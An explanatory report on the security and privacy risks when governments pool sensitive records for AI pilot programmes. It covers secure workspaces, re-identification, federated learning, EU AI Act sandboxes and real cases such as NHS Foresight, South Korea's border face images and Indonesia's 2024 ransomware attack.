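# Security risks when governments pool sensitive data for AI pilot programmes

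## What governments pool for AI pilots, and where it is exposed

Governments hold unusually detailed records about people, including hospital stays, tax returns, visa applications, passport photographs and soldiers' service files. They collected these records to treat patients, raise revenue or control borders. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) want them because models are trained on large numbers of real examples. A ministry that hopes to predict who will need care next winter, for instance, needs records of who needed it in past winters. The usual first step is an AI pilot, a time-limited trial in which developers build or test a system on real data before any decision to adopt it.

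A single database seldom holds everything a pilot needs, so officials copy records from one or more public bodies into a shared data pool where several users can work on them. Because the originals stay where they were, the pilot adds a second set of records, with its own administrators and passwords and often its own supplier.

### Workspaces, airlocks and sandboxes

The simplest way to let outsiders use a pool is to send them the files, but the sender must then trust them to handle the data properly. The alternative is a secure workspace, where approved users may analyse the data but may not take it away. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) describes how the operator gives each user a defined role, logs what they do, sets how much computing power they have and stops them from importing outside data without permission. Without that last control,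 a user could upload an electoral register, for example, and match it against the pool. Secure workspaces are also called trusted research environments, secure data environments or secure processing environments. Under the EU's 2025 regulation on the European Health Data Space, the public bodies that issue permits for reusing health records may give access only in such an environment.

Every file, result or model should pass a check, called the airlock, before it leaves the workspace. Outputs that fail go back to the user for revision. An administrator who copies the disk bypasses the airlock.

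The pooled records are usually de-identified, meaning staff have removed names and other direct identifiers. A birth year, a district and a rare illness may still together point to one person. Working out whom such a record describes is called re-identification.

"Sandbox" has two meanings in AI pilots. In computing, it is an isolated environment for running untrusted code, to limit the damage the code can do. A regulatory sandbox is a framework in which a public authority supervises developers while they build and test an AI system, sometimes under special legal permissions, and it may not include any computing environment. A manager who hears that a project is "in the sandbox" therefore still needs to ask where the data are held.

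### Four kinds of loss

Security specialists have long sorted harm to data into confidentiality, integrity and availability. Pools that outside developers use need a fourth heading, control.

Confidentiality is lost when someone reads a record they have no right to see. The harm is permanent because a leaked diagnosis, unlike a leaked password, cannot be replaced. Integrity is lost when an attacker or a mistake alters the records, and a model that learns from them will repeat the error without any sign that something is wrong. Availability is lost when the people who depend on the data or the service cannot reach it. Control is the government's ability to decide who uses the data and for what, and to stop that use. A ministry can lose control even when the other three are intact, for instance if a company holds an accurate and well-guarded copy under a contract that the ministry cannot afford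 to end.

A safeguard against one kind of loss can increase the risk of another. An extra backup improves availability but gives thieves another copy to target. Deleting the source data promptly when a pilot ends helps secrecy, but Brännvall and colleagues point out that nobody can then repeat the comparison that shows whether a released model depends on one individual's records.

### One programme from start to finish

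In an invented example, a health ministry wants to predict which people over 70 will need home care within a year, so that municipalities can plan their staffing. The ministry has hospital and prescription records, and the tax office has household incomes, which should improve the prediction. The developers are a university spin-off, a medical software company and a large technology firm. The technology firm also rents the ministry the computers on which the pool runs. The pilot is due to last eighteen months.

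Before any data moves, hospital records and tax files sit in separate databases, and wards use the hospital one day and night. Outside attackers can target either database, and each body's administrators can read most of what is in their own. The pilot adds an export, for which somebody creates an account that can read millions of rows at once. If the ministry forgets to close that account after the first transfer, an intruder could use it to get into the live hospital system and lock doctors out of their patients' files. This would probably be the worst damage in the whole programme, even though it would have nothing to do with AI.

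Exposure changes most when the copy arrives in the pool. Staff replace names with codes and then join the two sets, so that each person has one row. An intruder who wants both a pensioner's illnesses and their income now needs one break-in instead of two. The join also weakens the de-identification, because records with many attributes are easier to match against public information. Whether a row identifies someone also depends on who is looking at it. A developer may be unable to identify the person behind a row with an unusual income and two hospital stays, while a tax official with the original returns could do it in one search. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, likewise wrote in its draft guidelines of July 2026 that information can be anonymous for one party and not for another.

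The administrators who run the machine can read, copy or delete the entire pool, and somebody must also keep the table that links codes to names. The supplier has the hardware and perhaps the backups. In this programme the supplier also competes with the other two developers, whose code and results are on its computers. Mistakes at this stage can damage the data's integrity too, for example when a faulty join gives one pensioner another's income.

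The developers then log in to the workspace. They need to see the data to do their work, so encryption does little against a dishonest developer, and the ministry relies on the logs, the ban on downloads and the airlock. A developer can still photograph a screen or hide records inside a result that looks harmless. If a developer loses a password, an outsider can log in as an approved user. Developers also bring in code, software packages and often a pre-trained model, meaning an existing model that they train further. Brännvall and colleagues note that such a model may already have memorised personal data from its earlier training, which would bring other people's records into the workspace.

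After some months each developer has a trained model. Models can memorise details of particular people, so a given model may be anything from a harmless summary to a partial copy of the records. The ministry has to decide how to release it. If it hands over the weights (the numbers inside the model) as a file, the recipient can copy and probe them without limit, and the ministry cannot get them back. Alternatively, the ministry can keep the weights and offer a query service that gives users only the model's answers. It can then refuse users, cap the number of questions or close the service, but it cannot take back answers already given.

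If the ministry picks the software company's model and lets forty municipalities query it for the last six months, care coordinators will type in details of real clients, and whoever runs the service and keeps its logs will receive new personal data. Coordinators can also ask the model questions that nobody planned for. A cap on queries per account offers limited protection, because an attacker can use many accounts. Brännvall and colleagues cite a report by the AI company Anthropic of campaigns in which about 24,000 fraudulent accounts made over 16 million exchanges with its service in order to train imitations of its model. Those campaigns targeted a commercial product rather than medical histories, but the same method could work against a pilot, so a ministry should count queries across the whole service as well as per user. Failures of integrity and availability can also affect people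 directly at this stage, since a wrong score can send a carer to the wrong house.

When the eighteen months end, a secure workspace lets the ministry cut off access itself on the agreed day. If it had sent out files, it would have to trust three companies to delete them. Even with a workspace, much remains after access ends. Developers remember some of what they saw, recipients keep the results that passed the airlock, the operator keeps some data for audit, and a copy may have left by another route. In the invented programme, the technology firm also has backups, and the municipalities have grown used to the scores. If the pool exists only in a format that the firm's software reads, the ministry may face supplier lock-in, where leaving a supplier costs too much to be realistic.

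### Four real cases

Part of this sequence went wrong in each of four cases, only two of which were AI projects. In the first, researchers trained a model called Foresight on de-identified health records of about 57 million people in England. NHS England paused the work in 2025 after representatives of family doctors objected to the use of their patients' data. In the second, South Korea's justice ministry gave private companies face images of travellers, taken at the border, to develop identification software.

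Two incidents outside government AI pilots show risks that also apply to pooled data. In June 2024, ransomware locked Indonesia's national data centre, which ran ordinary government services. Offices that depend on a single pool would likewise all stop together if it were locked. Some approved researchers downloaded data from UK Biobank, a research database on half a million volunteers, and copies later turned up on public websites. Any pool that lets users download data runs the same risk.

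The disputes over both AI projects were about whether the body holding the data was entitled to use it that way, so they belong in the control category. Neither project began with a break-in. None of the four cases centred on altered records, though that may only be because alteration is hard to notice.

### What a regulatory sandbox adds

A programme like the invented example can run inside or outside a regulatory sandbox. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, traces the idea to British financial regulation in 2016. The EU included it in its 2024 AI Act. Under the Act, a competent authority offers developers a controlled framework in which to develop, train, validate and test an innovative system for a limited time, following a plan that both sides agree on.

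In a sandbox, the developer mostly gets advice. The European Commission's detailed rules of 10 November 2026, whose recitals appear in Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2487* (2026), list regulatory guidance, supervision of development and testing, and help with conformity assessment as the typical services. This can be very different from a data platform. Sweden's data protection authority, for example, runs its sandbox as a series of workshops over some months that ends in a public report. Three Swedish agencies and that authority also tried out an AI sandbox in which they discussed a description of one system, using questions drawn from the AI Act, with no personal data and no testing. Nobody seems to have counted how many sandboxes offer only guidance. Brännvall and colleagues say only that some centre on it, while others add technical tests that produce evidence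 for the authority.

Fewer schemes give developers a legal ground to process personal data that someone else collected for another purpose. The AI Act does so under conditions that include a substantial public interest. The EU's Interoperable Europe Act has a similar provision, but the sandboxes under its Cyber Resilience Act and Net-Zero Industry Act do not. The data protection authority helps supervise projects that process personal data.

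Under the November rules, completing a sandbox does not count as approval to sell an AI system or put it into use. Developers who follow the authority's guidance in good faith escape administrative fines under the AI Act but remain liable for damage to third parties (Future of Life Institute, *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches*, 2025). Supervision under the AI Act does not necessarily include a thorough security review either. Longo, Bagni and Seferi (2025), in *Unboxing the complexity of the AI regulatory sandboxes' ecosystem*, recommend that authorities check AI and cybersecurity compliance in the same sandbox, because AI systems are vulnerable to poisoned data and intrusion.

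### Where the EU's sandboxes stand

The AI Act originally required every member state to have at least one AI sandbox running, alone or jointly with others, by 2 August 2026. According to an August 2025 count by the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern, reported by Marcelin, Spain had a working sandbox, five countries were building one, four had declared that they would, and sixteen had not communicated any plans. In *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, Ahern (2025) identifies three difficulties: capacity, coordination, and making the sandboxes attractive to developers. Spain's sandbox opened in 2025 with twelve high-risk systems, and by December the Spanish AI agency had published guidelines based on the experience.

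Lawmakers then moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the amendment passed in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. It also allows the AI Office, the Commission's AI supervisor, to set up a sandbox at EU level, but this would help few health ministries because it is for systems under the AI Office's direct supervision. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) describes these as mainly systems whose developer, or a company in the same group, also made the underlying general-purpose model, along with systems built into very large online platforms. In the invented programme, the technology firm might qualify, but the spin-off and the software company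 probably would not.

The number of national sandboxes running today is harder to establish. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (May 2026) still gave it as one out of 27, but that may be Ahern's figure from August 2025. The Future of Life Institute had described Denmark's sandbox as operational even before Ahern counted, so the total probably depends on what one counts as a sandbox under the Act. Trial versions also complicate the count. Germany's network regulator has run a simulated sandbox, and an EU-funded project planned to take up to 90 cases through pilot sandboxes between October 2025 and June 2026.

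On 4 December 2026, EU member states agreed a non-binding recommendation on regulatory sandboxes in all fields, including AI. According to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026), it calls for procedures to suspend or end experiments that fail or could cause harm. For a pilot that uses pooled records, such a procedure would have to cover copies of the records and models trained on them, as well as the experiment itself.

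## Deciding whether to pool the data and what to leave out

In the invented home-care programme, the health ministry's most important security decision is how much the developers need to see, from no personal data to a full copy of everything. It makes this decision before anybody opens an export account. Each step towards the full copy may improve the prediction but gives an intruder more to steal. It makes sense to start with the least data and move to a larger option only when somebody can say what the smaller one failed to do.

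### Starting without real records

Some pilots need only published totals. A municipality deciding how many carers to hire next winter needs a single forecast for its whole area, and statistics on age, household size and past use of home care may be enough to produce it. Because the pilot holds no personal records, a break-in would not expose any. However, a coordinator cannot use totals to predict which of two 82-year-olds will need help, so the ministry must first decide whether it wants a staffing forecast or a score for each person. The home-care programme's stated aim is staffing, which is a reason to try the totals first.

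The next option is synthetic records, meaning invented rows in the same format as real ones. One way to make them is to simulate people from published statistics. *Animarium* (2026) describes an artificial Italian population made this way. In Castenaso, the smallest municipality, the 16,357 simulated residents have only 3,024 different full names, and 94.4% share theirs with somebody else. Because the simulation uses no real person's record, it cannot reveal one. The remaining danger is that a reader mistakes a simulated 45-year-old with a medical degree for a real doctor. For health data, *PySynthea* (2026) presents software that generates synthetic patient records on a large scale. However, simulated records contain only the patterns that the modellers put in. A developer will not discover from them that a second fall within three months often leads to home care unless the modellers included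 that pattern.

The alternative is to train a generator on real records and have it produce new ones. Yan, Pilgram and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Benchmark Health Data Using a Tabular Diffusion Transformer*, use a model that learns to turn random noise into plausible rows of a table. Such a generator can pick up patterns that nobody specified, but it may also reproduce rows it has memorised, especially those of unusual people. Suppose the ministry's files include a man of 97 with a rare blood disease and a very high income. His neighbours may recognise him if the generator produces somebody just like him, but if it produces nobody similar, developers learn nothing about people like him. Until somebody has tested such data, the ministry should guard it as carefully as de-identified records.

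Either kind of synthetic data is good enough for much of the early work. Developers can write and debug their code on it, and the ministry can drop weak bidders before anyone works with real records.

### Sending the computation to the records

OpenSAFELY is a platform that the University of Oxford developed for research on English family doctors' records. According to *NHS OpenSAFELY* (2025), researchers write their analysis on randomly generated dummy records, and the platform then runs the code on the real ones, which the researchers never handle. Staff check the results before releasing them. Pulse's *GPs instructed to make anonymised patient data available for research* reports that the health secretary has directed practices to take part. In January 2026, OpenSAFELY (2026) told its oversight board that over 80% of practices had agreed to activate the service and that a few projects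 unrelated to COVID were testing it.

Several agencies can apply the same idea through federated analysis, in which each agency runs the same query on its own records and returns only the result. For example, to find the average income of people over 70, ten agencies could each send the sum of those incomes and the number of people counted. A coordinator would then divide the combined sum by the combined count, giving the same answer as a merged database.

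Federated learning does this with the training of a model:

1. The coordinator sends every agency the same starting model.
2. Each agency trains it for a while on its own records.
3. Each agency sends back its changed weights, or the changes alone. These are the updates.
4. The coordinator averages them, giving agencies with more records more say. If an agency with 300,000 records arrives at 0.5 for some weight and one with 100,000 arrives at 0.9, the average is 0.6.
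5. The coordinator sends out the averaged model, and the agencies repeat the process, often for many rounds.

*Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) applies this kind of training to electronic health records. The main advantage is that nobody creates a second copy of the data. An agency that becomes worried can stop answering requests, and its records will still be in their original location.

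The method requires every agency to have suitable computers, staff who can run the code, and records in the same format. It is much easier when the agencies hold the same columns about different people, as ten regional hospital authorities would. In the home-care programme, the ministry holds pensioners' illnesses and the tax office holds the same pensioners' incomes, so the two bodies would have to match their rows and exchange partial calculations throughout the training. This is slower, and without extra cryptography each body learns who is in the other's files.

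The exchanged results can also reveal records. Suppose an agency reports that twelve women in a district take a drug, and then that eleven do when women born in March 1950 are left out. If only one woman in the district was born that month, the person asking knows that she takes it. Agencies can refuse to report small counts, but neither count here is very small, so they also need to compare each query with earlier ones.

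Updates can reveal even more. Take a simple model that multiplies a pensioner's income by one weight and their number of hospital stays by another, then adds a constant. Standard training changes each weight in proportion to the error times the matching input, and the constant in proportion to the error alone. If an agency trains on a single pensioner with an income of 31,000 and two hospital stays, and the error is 0.2, the three changes are in the ratio 6,200 to 0.4 to 0.2. Anyone who sees them can divide the first two by the third and get back 31,000 and 2. Averaging an update over thousands of people mixes their values together and makes individual values much harder to recover, but small batches and many rounds make it easier.

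Agencies can hide their separate updates with a method called secure aggregation. One agency adds a large random number to its update, another subtracts the same number, and the coordinator sees only a total in which the two cancel. This stops a curious coordinator from reading any one agency's update, but the finished model can still contain memorised records. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the result, reduces that risk but usually makes the model less accurate. Secure aggregation also makes it harder to notice when a hacked agency sends false updates.

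### Taking a reduced table or copying everything

If the developers must have real records in one place, the ministry can still leave most of them out. If it holds records on 5 million people, of whom 700,000 are over 70, exporting only those 700,000 keeps 86% of the patients out of the pool. The ministry can then cut columns that have no plausible link to home care, replace exact incomes with bands and exact dates with months, and drop everything older than a few years. When a developer asks for another column, ministry staff can test on their own machines how much it improves the prediction before agreeing.

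Cutting a table down before sharing it risks removing something the pilot needs, because nobody knows in advance which columns will matter. Adding a column back later means another export. Experts whom the US Government Accountability Office consulted for *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that removing data to protect privacy can noticeably worsen a model, because useful predictions in health or finance often depend on accurate and intimate information.

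Copying everything avoids these problems. Researchers can ask new questions without a new export, and the data include enough rare cases to be useful. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* gives this as a reason for training on the whole population, since smaller datasets often overlook minority groups and rare diseases. That argument is good for a model meant to cover every disease, but much weaker for one predicting home care among the over-70s. A full copy also gives attackers the largest possible target.

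### What concentration does to the risk

Suppose ten agencies hold 5 million records each, about different people, and each database has a 2% chance of a breach in any year. For simplicity, assume that a breach exposes the whole database and that breaches happen independently. The expected loss is then 100,000 records a year for each agency (2% of 5 million) and 1 million for all ten.

| Arrangement | Chance of at least one breach in a year | Expected loss per year | Chance of losing all 50 million in a year |
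|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate databases | 18% | 1 million records | practically none |
| One merged pool, originals deleted | 2% | 1 million records | 2% |
| Ten databases plus a pilot copy of all of them | 20% | 2 million records | 2% |

Merging the databases doesn't change the average loss, but it makes losses rarer and larger. With separate databases, some agency loses 5 million records about once every five years. With one pool, a loss happens about once every fifty years, but it includes every agency's records. A pilot normally carries both risks, because the agencies keep their original databases after the data is copied into the pool, so the expected loss doubles.

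Supporters of pooling reply that one well-defended pool may be safer than ten weak databases. Some evidence suggests that scattered records are unevenly protected. IBTimes UK's *NHS Data Breach Crisis Revealed as Only 400 of Almost 3,000 Cases* (2026) reports that NHS trusts, which run England's hospitals, have investigated 2,914 breaches of patient data since 2021 and referred only 409 to the regulator. Monitoring also varied from trust to trust, whereas a single pool could at least have one logging standard. But the figures count incidents, not exposed records, so they cannot show how likely a whole database is to leak.

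Pooling lowers the expected loss only if the pool replaces the ten databases and its chance of a breach is below their average, weighted by size if they differ. If the yearly chance falls from 2% to 0.5%, the expected loss falls from 1 million records a year to 250,000. A pilot copy adds to the expected loss because the original databases remain in place. Even if the copy's chance of a breach is only 0.2%, a tenth of the agencies' rate, it adds 100,000 records a year.

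The pool does look better if the alternative is to send out files. If three developers would each have received all 50 million records and kept them no more safely than an agency does, their copies would add 3 million records a year to the expected loss. One shared pool with the same 2% annual risk would add 1 million. The ministry should therefore compare the pool with whatever the developers would otherwise have received.

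The table may understate the risk of either option. A pool of 50 million records is worth more effort to an attacker than a database of 5 million, so its chance of a breach may well be higher than 2%. But if all ten agencies use the same supplier's software, one flaw could expose all ten databases, and keeping them apart protects less than it seems to. The risk also grows the longer a copy is kept. At 2% a year, a copy has about a 3% chance of a breach over an eighteen-month pilot, and nearly 10% over five years if somebody forgets to delete it.

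### Why removing names is not enough

Records without names can still be narrowed down to a few people, although officials often answer such worries by pointing out that the pool holds no names. For example, a register of 500,000 adults aged 40 to 69 might omit names, addresses and identity numbers but keep each person's sex and month and year of birth. With 360 possible birth months and two sexes, that makes 720 groups of about 694 people each. If the register also gives the person's home district, and there are 100 districts, the average group shrinks to about seven.

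Suppose a colleague knows that a woman in one of these groups went into hospital on 14 May. Even if each of the other six had one admission that year, on a random day, the chance that any of them shares her date is under 2%. A search for her group and that date will normally return one row, or none if she is missing from the register. That row also contains every other diagnosis she has had. The group sizes are averages, and in a thinly populated district, birth month and sex alone may be enough to identify someone.

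Coarser data make people harder to identify, but long histories are still hard to disguise because each event narrows the search. If the same register gives year of birth instead of month, it has 6,000 groups of about 83 people. If it also gives only the quarter of each hospital stay, and everybody had one stay that year, about 21 people would match the colleague's search. But a colleague who knows the quarters of her stays in three successive years could narrow the search to one or two people.

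medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025) raises the same problem with real records. In this complaint to the UK data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, the medical privacy campaign group argued that a woman who has given birth three or more times is almost certainly unique in NHS England's pandemic data. Staff remove the children's dates of birth, but the dates of the mother's own maternity care remain, and a code links them to the rest of her history.

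The group also quoted the regulator's guidance that records with codes in place of names are still personal data. According to the web magazine DESIblitz, an NHS England spokesperson had said that the data behind Foresight was anonymised and that data protection law therefore did not apply. A ministry that mistakes coded records for anonymised ones may skip the safeguards that the law requires for personal data.

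A motivated intruder test checks more directly than arithmetic whether people can be identified. The tester acts as someone with ordinary skills and a reason to look, and tries to identify people in the data using publicly available information. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026) applies the method to search data prepared for release under the EU's Digital Markets Act. A ministry could commission such a test on its reduced table before the export. The test needs repeating from time to time because new datasets keep appearing, and the experts on the GAO panel warned that AI can match seemingly anonymous datasets against each other.

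### Two pools with a disputed purpose

The disputes over Foresight and the South Korean face images turned on why officials had first collected the records.

Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained Foresight on more than 10 billion events, such as admissions and diagnoses, from November 2018 to December 2023. The model predicts the next event in a patient's history, much as autocomplete predicts the next word. It was trained inside NHS England's secure workspace and never left it. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied the computing power, and NHS England says neither had access to the data or the model.

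The difficulty was that NHS England had collected the family doctors' records under a direction that covered only COVID-19 purposes (NHS England, *GP data for consented research service*). The project's goals went further. Of the three aims that project researcher Ellershaw listed in his slides, *Foresight* (2025), only predicting direct and indirect COVID outcomes is plainly about COVID. The other two were to show that the NHS could train AI on national data and to stimulate debate about using NHS data to improve all patient care.

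On 29 May 2025 the joint IT committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners asked NHS England to pause the project and refer itself to the regulator. Doctors on the committee had not known that the model was using the COVID data. NHS England agreed to pause it while its data protection officer reviewed the matter (Digital Health News, *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern*, 2025). The college warned that advances in AI would suffer if patients lost trust (RCGP, 2025).

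The two sides also disagreed about whether anybody had properly approved the project. NHS England told Digital Health News that the doctors' advisory group had reviewed the data sharing agreement. medConfidential replied that the group had discussed the agreement in 2020 and 2021, before Foresight began in 2023, and that it could find no minutes mentioning the model. Both accounts can be true, because an approval for a broad research programme had been extended to a project that did not exist when the doctors gave their advice. A health minister added that the agreement was older than NHS England's current advisory group, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Medical Records* (2025). According to medConfidential, the current group looked at the same consortium's other pending projects in June 2025 and did not support most of them.

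The project is still paused. medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, a hostile account from 2026, reports that the regulator found NHS England legally responsible for the data, rather than the research charity that led the work. The researchers wrote in an August 2026 preprint that they had not yet asked to export any results from the workspace when the pause began. Nobody had submitted the project for approval since then, according to medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026).

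Government directions of February 2026 widened the permitted uses of the COVID collection. According to NHS England's *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026* (2026), they allow its use in wider research if participants have agreed, or if a consultee has agreed for those who cannot decide for themselves. The directions would not cover Foresight, which took in 57 million people's data without asking each of them.

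The South Korean project moved the data much further. Under an April 2019 agreement, the justice ministry passed travellers' face images, with their nationality, sex and age, to the science ministry, which gave them to private companies. The companies were to develop a system that could recognise people at Incheon airport without passport scans and spot unusual behaviour. Hankyoreh's *S. Korean government provided 170M facial images obtained in immigration process* (2021) revealed the details from ministry documents obtained by a member of parliament. About 120 million of the images showed foreigners. The companies used 100 million of these for training and 20 million for testing. Another 57.6 million images showed South Koreans who had signed up for automated passport gates.

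The justice ministry acknowledged that it had not asked for consent. After taking legal advice, it had concluded that the project fell within the original purpose of immigration control, because both the photographs and the new system served to identify travellers. Critics answered that the law requires separate consent before an organisation passes on sensitive data such as faces. Almost any new border system could count as immigration control, so the ministry's reading would have set few limits on reusing the data.

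In February 2026 the Constitutional Court unanimously dismissed the complaints without ruling on that question. The project had ended in December 2021, the ministry had destroyed the images in March 2022, and the court saw no concrete risk of a repeat. Asia Business Daily's *Constitutional Court Dismisses Petition Over Providing Immigration Biometric Data* gives figures of 24 companies and 1.7 billion items. The second figure is probably an error, since the article's subheading gives 170 million and the numbers in Hankyoreh add up to about 178 million. The court's reported reasons cover the images but not the algorithms that the companies had already trained on them.

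In both countries the officials had some legal argument, but it became public only after the work had begun. A ministry can avoid this by writing down the purposes of the original collection and the pilot side by side, and showing them to the data subjects' representatives before the export. It should do this for each new project that uses the pool, however broad the first approval was.

### What Article 59 of the AI Act allows

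Article 59 of the AI Act lets developers reuse personal data in a regulatory sandbox only if they meet all ten of its conditions. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 59* includes amendments up to 27 July 2026.

The first two conditions determine whether a project qualifies. The system must serve a substantial public interest in public safety and health, the environment, sustainable energy, transport and critical infrastructure, or public services. Home care would probably fit. The data must also be necessary to meet one of the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those on data quality or accuracy, and anonymised, synthetic or other non-personal data must not be enough to meet it. The ministry therefore needs evidence that it tried totals and synthetic records and that they were not enough. A developer whose system is not high-risk may struggle to use Article 59, because those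 requirements would not apply to the system.

During the work, someone must watch for high risks to the people in the data and be able to stop the processing. The records must be in an isolated environment that only authorised people can access and that is "under the control of the prospective provider". This wording fits the home-care programme badly, because the ministry runs the workspace so that the developers do not control it. The ministry might count as the provider if it puts the finished system into service under its own name. If not, it should settle the point with the sandbox authority before the export.

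Two further conditions would probably rule out the last six months of the programme, when the forty municipalities are supposed to receive scores for real pensioners and plan their care accordingly. Developers may share the original data only as EU data protection law allows, and they may not share personal data created in the sandbox with anybody outside it. The processing also may not lead to decisions that affect the people in the data. The ministry would need a different legal ground for those six months.

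The remaining conditions require developers to protect the data and delete it when they leave the sandbox or when the retention period ends. They keep the logs for as long as they take part, unless another law provides otherwise. That may be too short, since a leak can come to light long after a pilot closes, and the ministry should check whether national law lets it keep the logs for longer. Developers must also keep a full description of the training and testing with the results, and the authority's website must carry a short summary of the project. The summary can leave out sensitive operational data on policing, border control, immigration or asylum, so the public might learn little about a project like the South Korean one.

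Processing for criminal investigations needs its own EU or national law in addition to the ten conditions. Article 59 also does not override any law that limits a dataset to stated purposes. If an EU country had collected doctors' records under a law that allowed their use only for COVID work, a ministry could not use them for anything else in a sandbox.

### What US agencies have to work out for themselves

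The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) instructs US federal agencies on AI. In March 2026 GAO reported on how well OMB's guidance covers privacy. GAO had convened twelve experts for three days in January 2025, and they named ten risks and thirteen challenges. Several of the risks arise directly from pooling: scattered facts about one person can be combined, people can be re-identified, data can be used for a new purpose, and data are hard to remove from a system once they are in it.

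In April 2025 OMB told agencies to update their privacy policies for AI by the end of that year, but it did not specify which privacy risks to consider. The auditors compared its guidance with the ten challenges that such guidance could reasonably address. They judged that it fully addressed two (staff skills and the ability to expand AI systems with privacy protections in place) and partly addressed the other eight.

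Anyone planning to pool data will find no specific advice from the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) on how to store data so that the sensitive part can be kept separate, test a model without exposing records, or weigh privacy against accuracy. OMB has also set no clear privacy rules for agencies that build AI themselves. Agencies must normally write a privacy impact assessment before they develop or buy a system that handles identifiable information, but OMB has not explained how these assessments should cover AI.

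The experts also worried that agencies could stretch an exemption in the Privacy Act of 1974 to cover very broad uses of data with AI, much as the South Korean ministry stretched the purpose of immigration control. The exemption lets agencies disclose records for a "routine use", which they largely define themselves in a public notice.

GAO relied on expert opinion and a comparison of documents, so its report cannot show that agencies with better guidance lose fewer records. It does suggest that many agencies want more help. In an earlier GAO review in 2022, privacy officials at 20 of 24 large agencies said they had trouble applying privacy requirements to new technologies, and 13 of those agencies blamed a lack of guidance or expertise. GAO recommended that OMB give examples of known privacy risks and fill the eight gaps through guidance or shared information. OMB did not comment on the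 draft. Until it acts, an agency that wants to pool records has to write its own rules on these points.

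## Protecting the platform against theft, ransomware and loss

Once the health ministry has decided which records to pool, it has to run a platform that thieves and extortionists may want to break into. The platform can also lose data through a fire or a mistaken deletion. Indonesia lost government data in an attack in June 2024, and South Korea lost more in a fire in September 2025. The data centres involved ran ordinary government services, not AI pilots.

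### The attack in Surabaya

Indonesia had been moving its agencies' systems towards a single national data centre. During its construction, the communications ministry hired companies to run temporary sites. ANTARA's *Sejumlah layanan berangsur pulih usai gangguan PDNS 2* describes two working sites, in Tangerang and Surabaya, and a "cold" backup site in Batam, which does not take over automatically when another site fails.

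At about 23:15 on 17 June 2024, somebody tried to switch off Windows Defender, the antivirus program on the Surabaya servers. At 00:54 on 20 June, the intruders began installing malicious files, deleting system files and stopping services, and a minute later Defender crashed. ANTARA's *Menkominfo jelaskan kronologi serangan siber PDNS 2* (2024) reports that the communications minister gave parliament this timeline a week later. The operators had about two days between the first known sign and the damage. An alarm triggered when antivirus software stopped might have been enough to prevent the damage, if somebody had been on duty to respond.

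The intruders used ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that only the attacker's key can open them. Indonesia's cyber agency, BSSN, identified it as Brain Cipher, an updated version of the well-known program LockBit 3.0, according to *Ransomware attack puts pressure on govt to fix digital infrastructure* (Indra, 2024). Immigration systems went down, and long queues formed at airports. The education ministry lost 47 online services, including the one for student grants, and officials had to run building tenders for the new capital by hand.

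Indonesia's government refused to pay the US$8 million demanded in a ransomware attack. The minister admitted at a parliamentary hearing that only 2% of the affected data had a backup (Tanamal and Sekar, 2024, *Public urge immediate data collection after ransomware attack*). The head of BSSN, the national cyber agency, told the same hearing that the main problem was governance, but Meutya Hafid, who chaired the parliamentary commission, called it "stupidity" (iTnews Asia, *Bulk of Indonesia data hit by cyberattack not backed up*).

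Immigration services came back within days because staff moved the data to Amazon's commercial cloud, according to Security Management's *Indonesia Refuses to Pay $8M Ransom in Data Center Cyberattack*. Most other bodies had to wait. On 3 July the attackers released the decryption key for free. *Indonesia says it has begun recovering data after major ransomware attack* (Dissent, 2024) reports that they also apologised, and that the government was recovering encrypted data by mid-July. By 9 August about 90% of the disrupted services were running again, according to the ministry's new director general, quoted in *Temporary National Data Center recovers 90 pct of services after June cyberattack* (Shafira, 2024). A running service may still lack its old records, and the ministry said some data problems remained. Nobody has published how much of the recovery depended on the free key.

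A document also surfaced online listing user names and passwords for the site, including the administrator's password, "Admin#1234". No investigator has publicly said that the intruders got in with these credentials, so the document is evidence of careless practice but may not explain the breach.

The evidence that the attackers did not also steal data is weaker than the government suggested. The ministry later told a court that the forensic work had found no sign that anyone copied records out. But the ransomware had also encrypted much of the evidence, which BSSN said limited the investigation (InfoKomputer's *Duh, Data PDNS yang Terserang Ransomware Tidak Bisa Dipulihkan* (2024)). An operator that sends its logs to a separate machine as they are written can tell with more confidence whether data was stolen.

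### Who was supposed to make the backups

The site backed up an agency's machines only if the agency filed a ticket listing the ones to copy. A consumer group sued the ministry over this, and the ministry's defence appears in Pengadilan Tata Usaha Negara Jakarta's *Putusan Nomor 269/G/TF/2024/PTUN.JKT* (2024), the judgment of Jakarta's administrative court. Under the terms of December 2023, the ministry was responsible for the hardware, the network and the software that ran the virtual machines, and each agency for its own applications and data. The ministry argued that every backup costs money and that agencies know best which of their machines matter.

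The argument has some merit, since a host cannot easily tell a tax register from a forgotten test server. But the ministry's own filing quotes a 2021 BSSN regulation that lists regular backups of information and software among the procedures for the national centre. The judges dismissed the case because the consumer group had no direct interest in it, so they did not rule on which side was right.

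The rules also required the agencies to use the national centre and then made them responsible for data on machines they did not control, as Stratsea's *Indonesia's Cybersecurity Disaster* (2024) points out. Some had skipped the optional backup for lack of money, according to the minister cited in Collins's *Indonesia president orders audit of government data centers*. Weeks after the attack, 134 of the 283 users of the temporary centres had still not asked for backups, and the ministry was sending them reminders.

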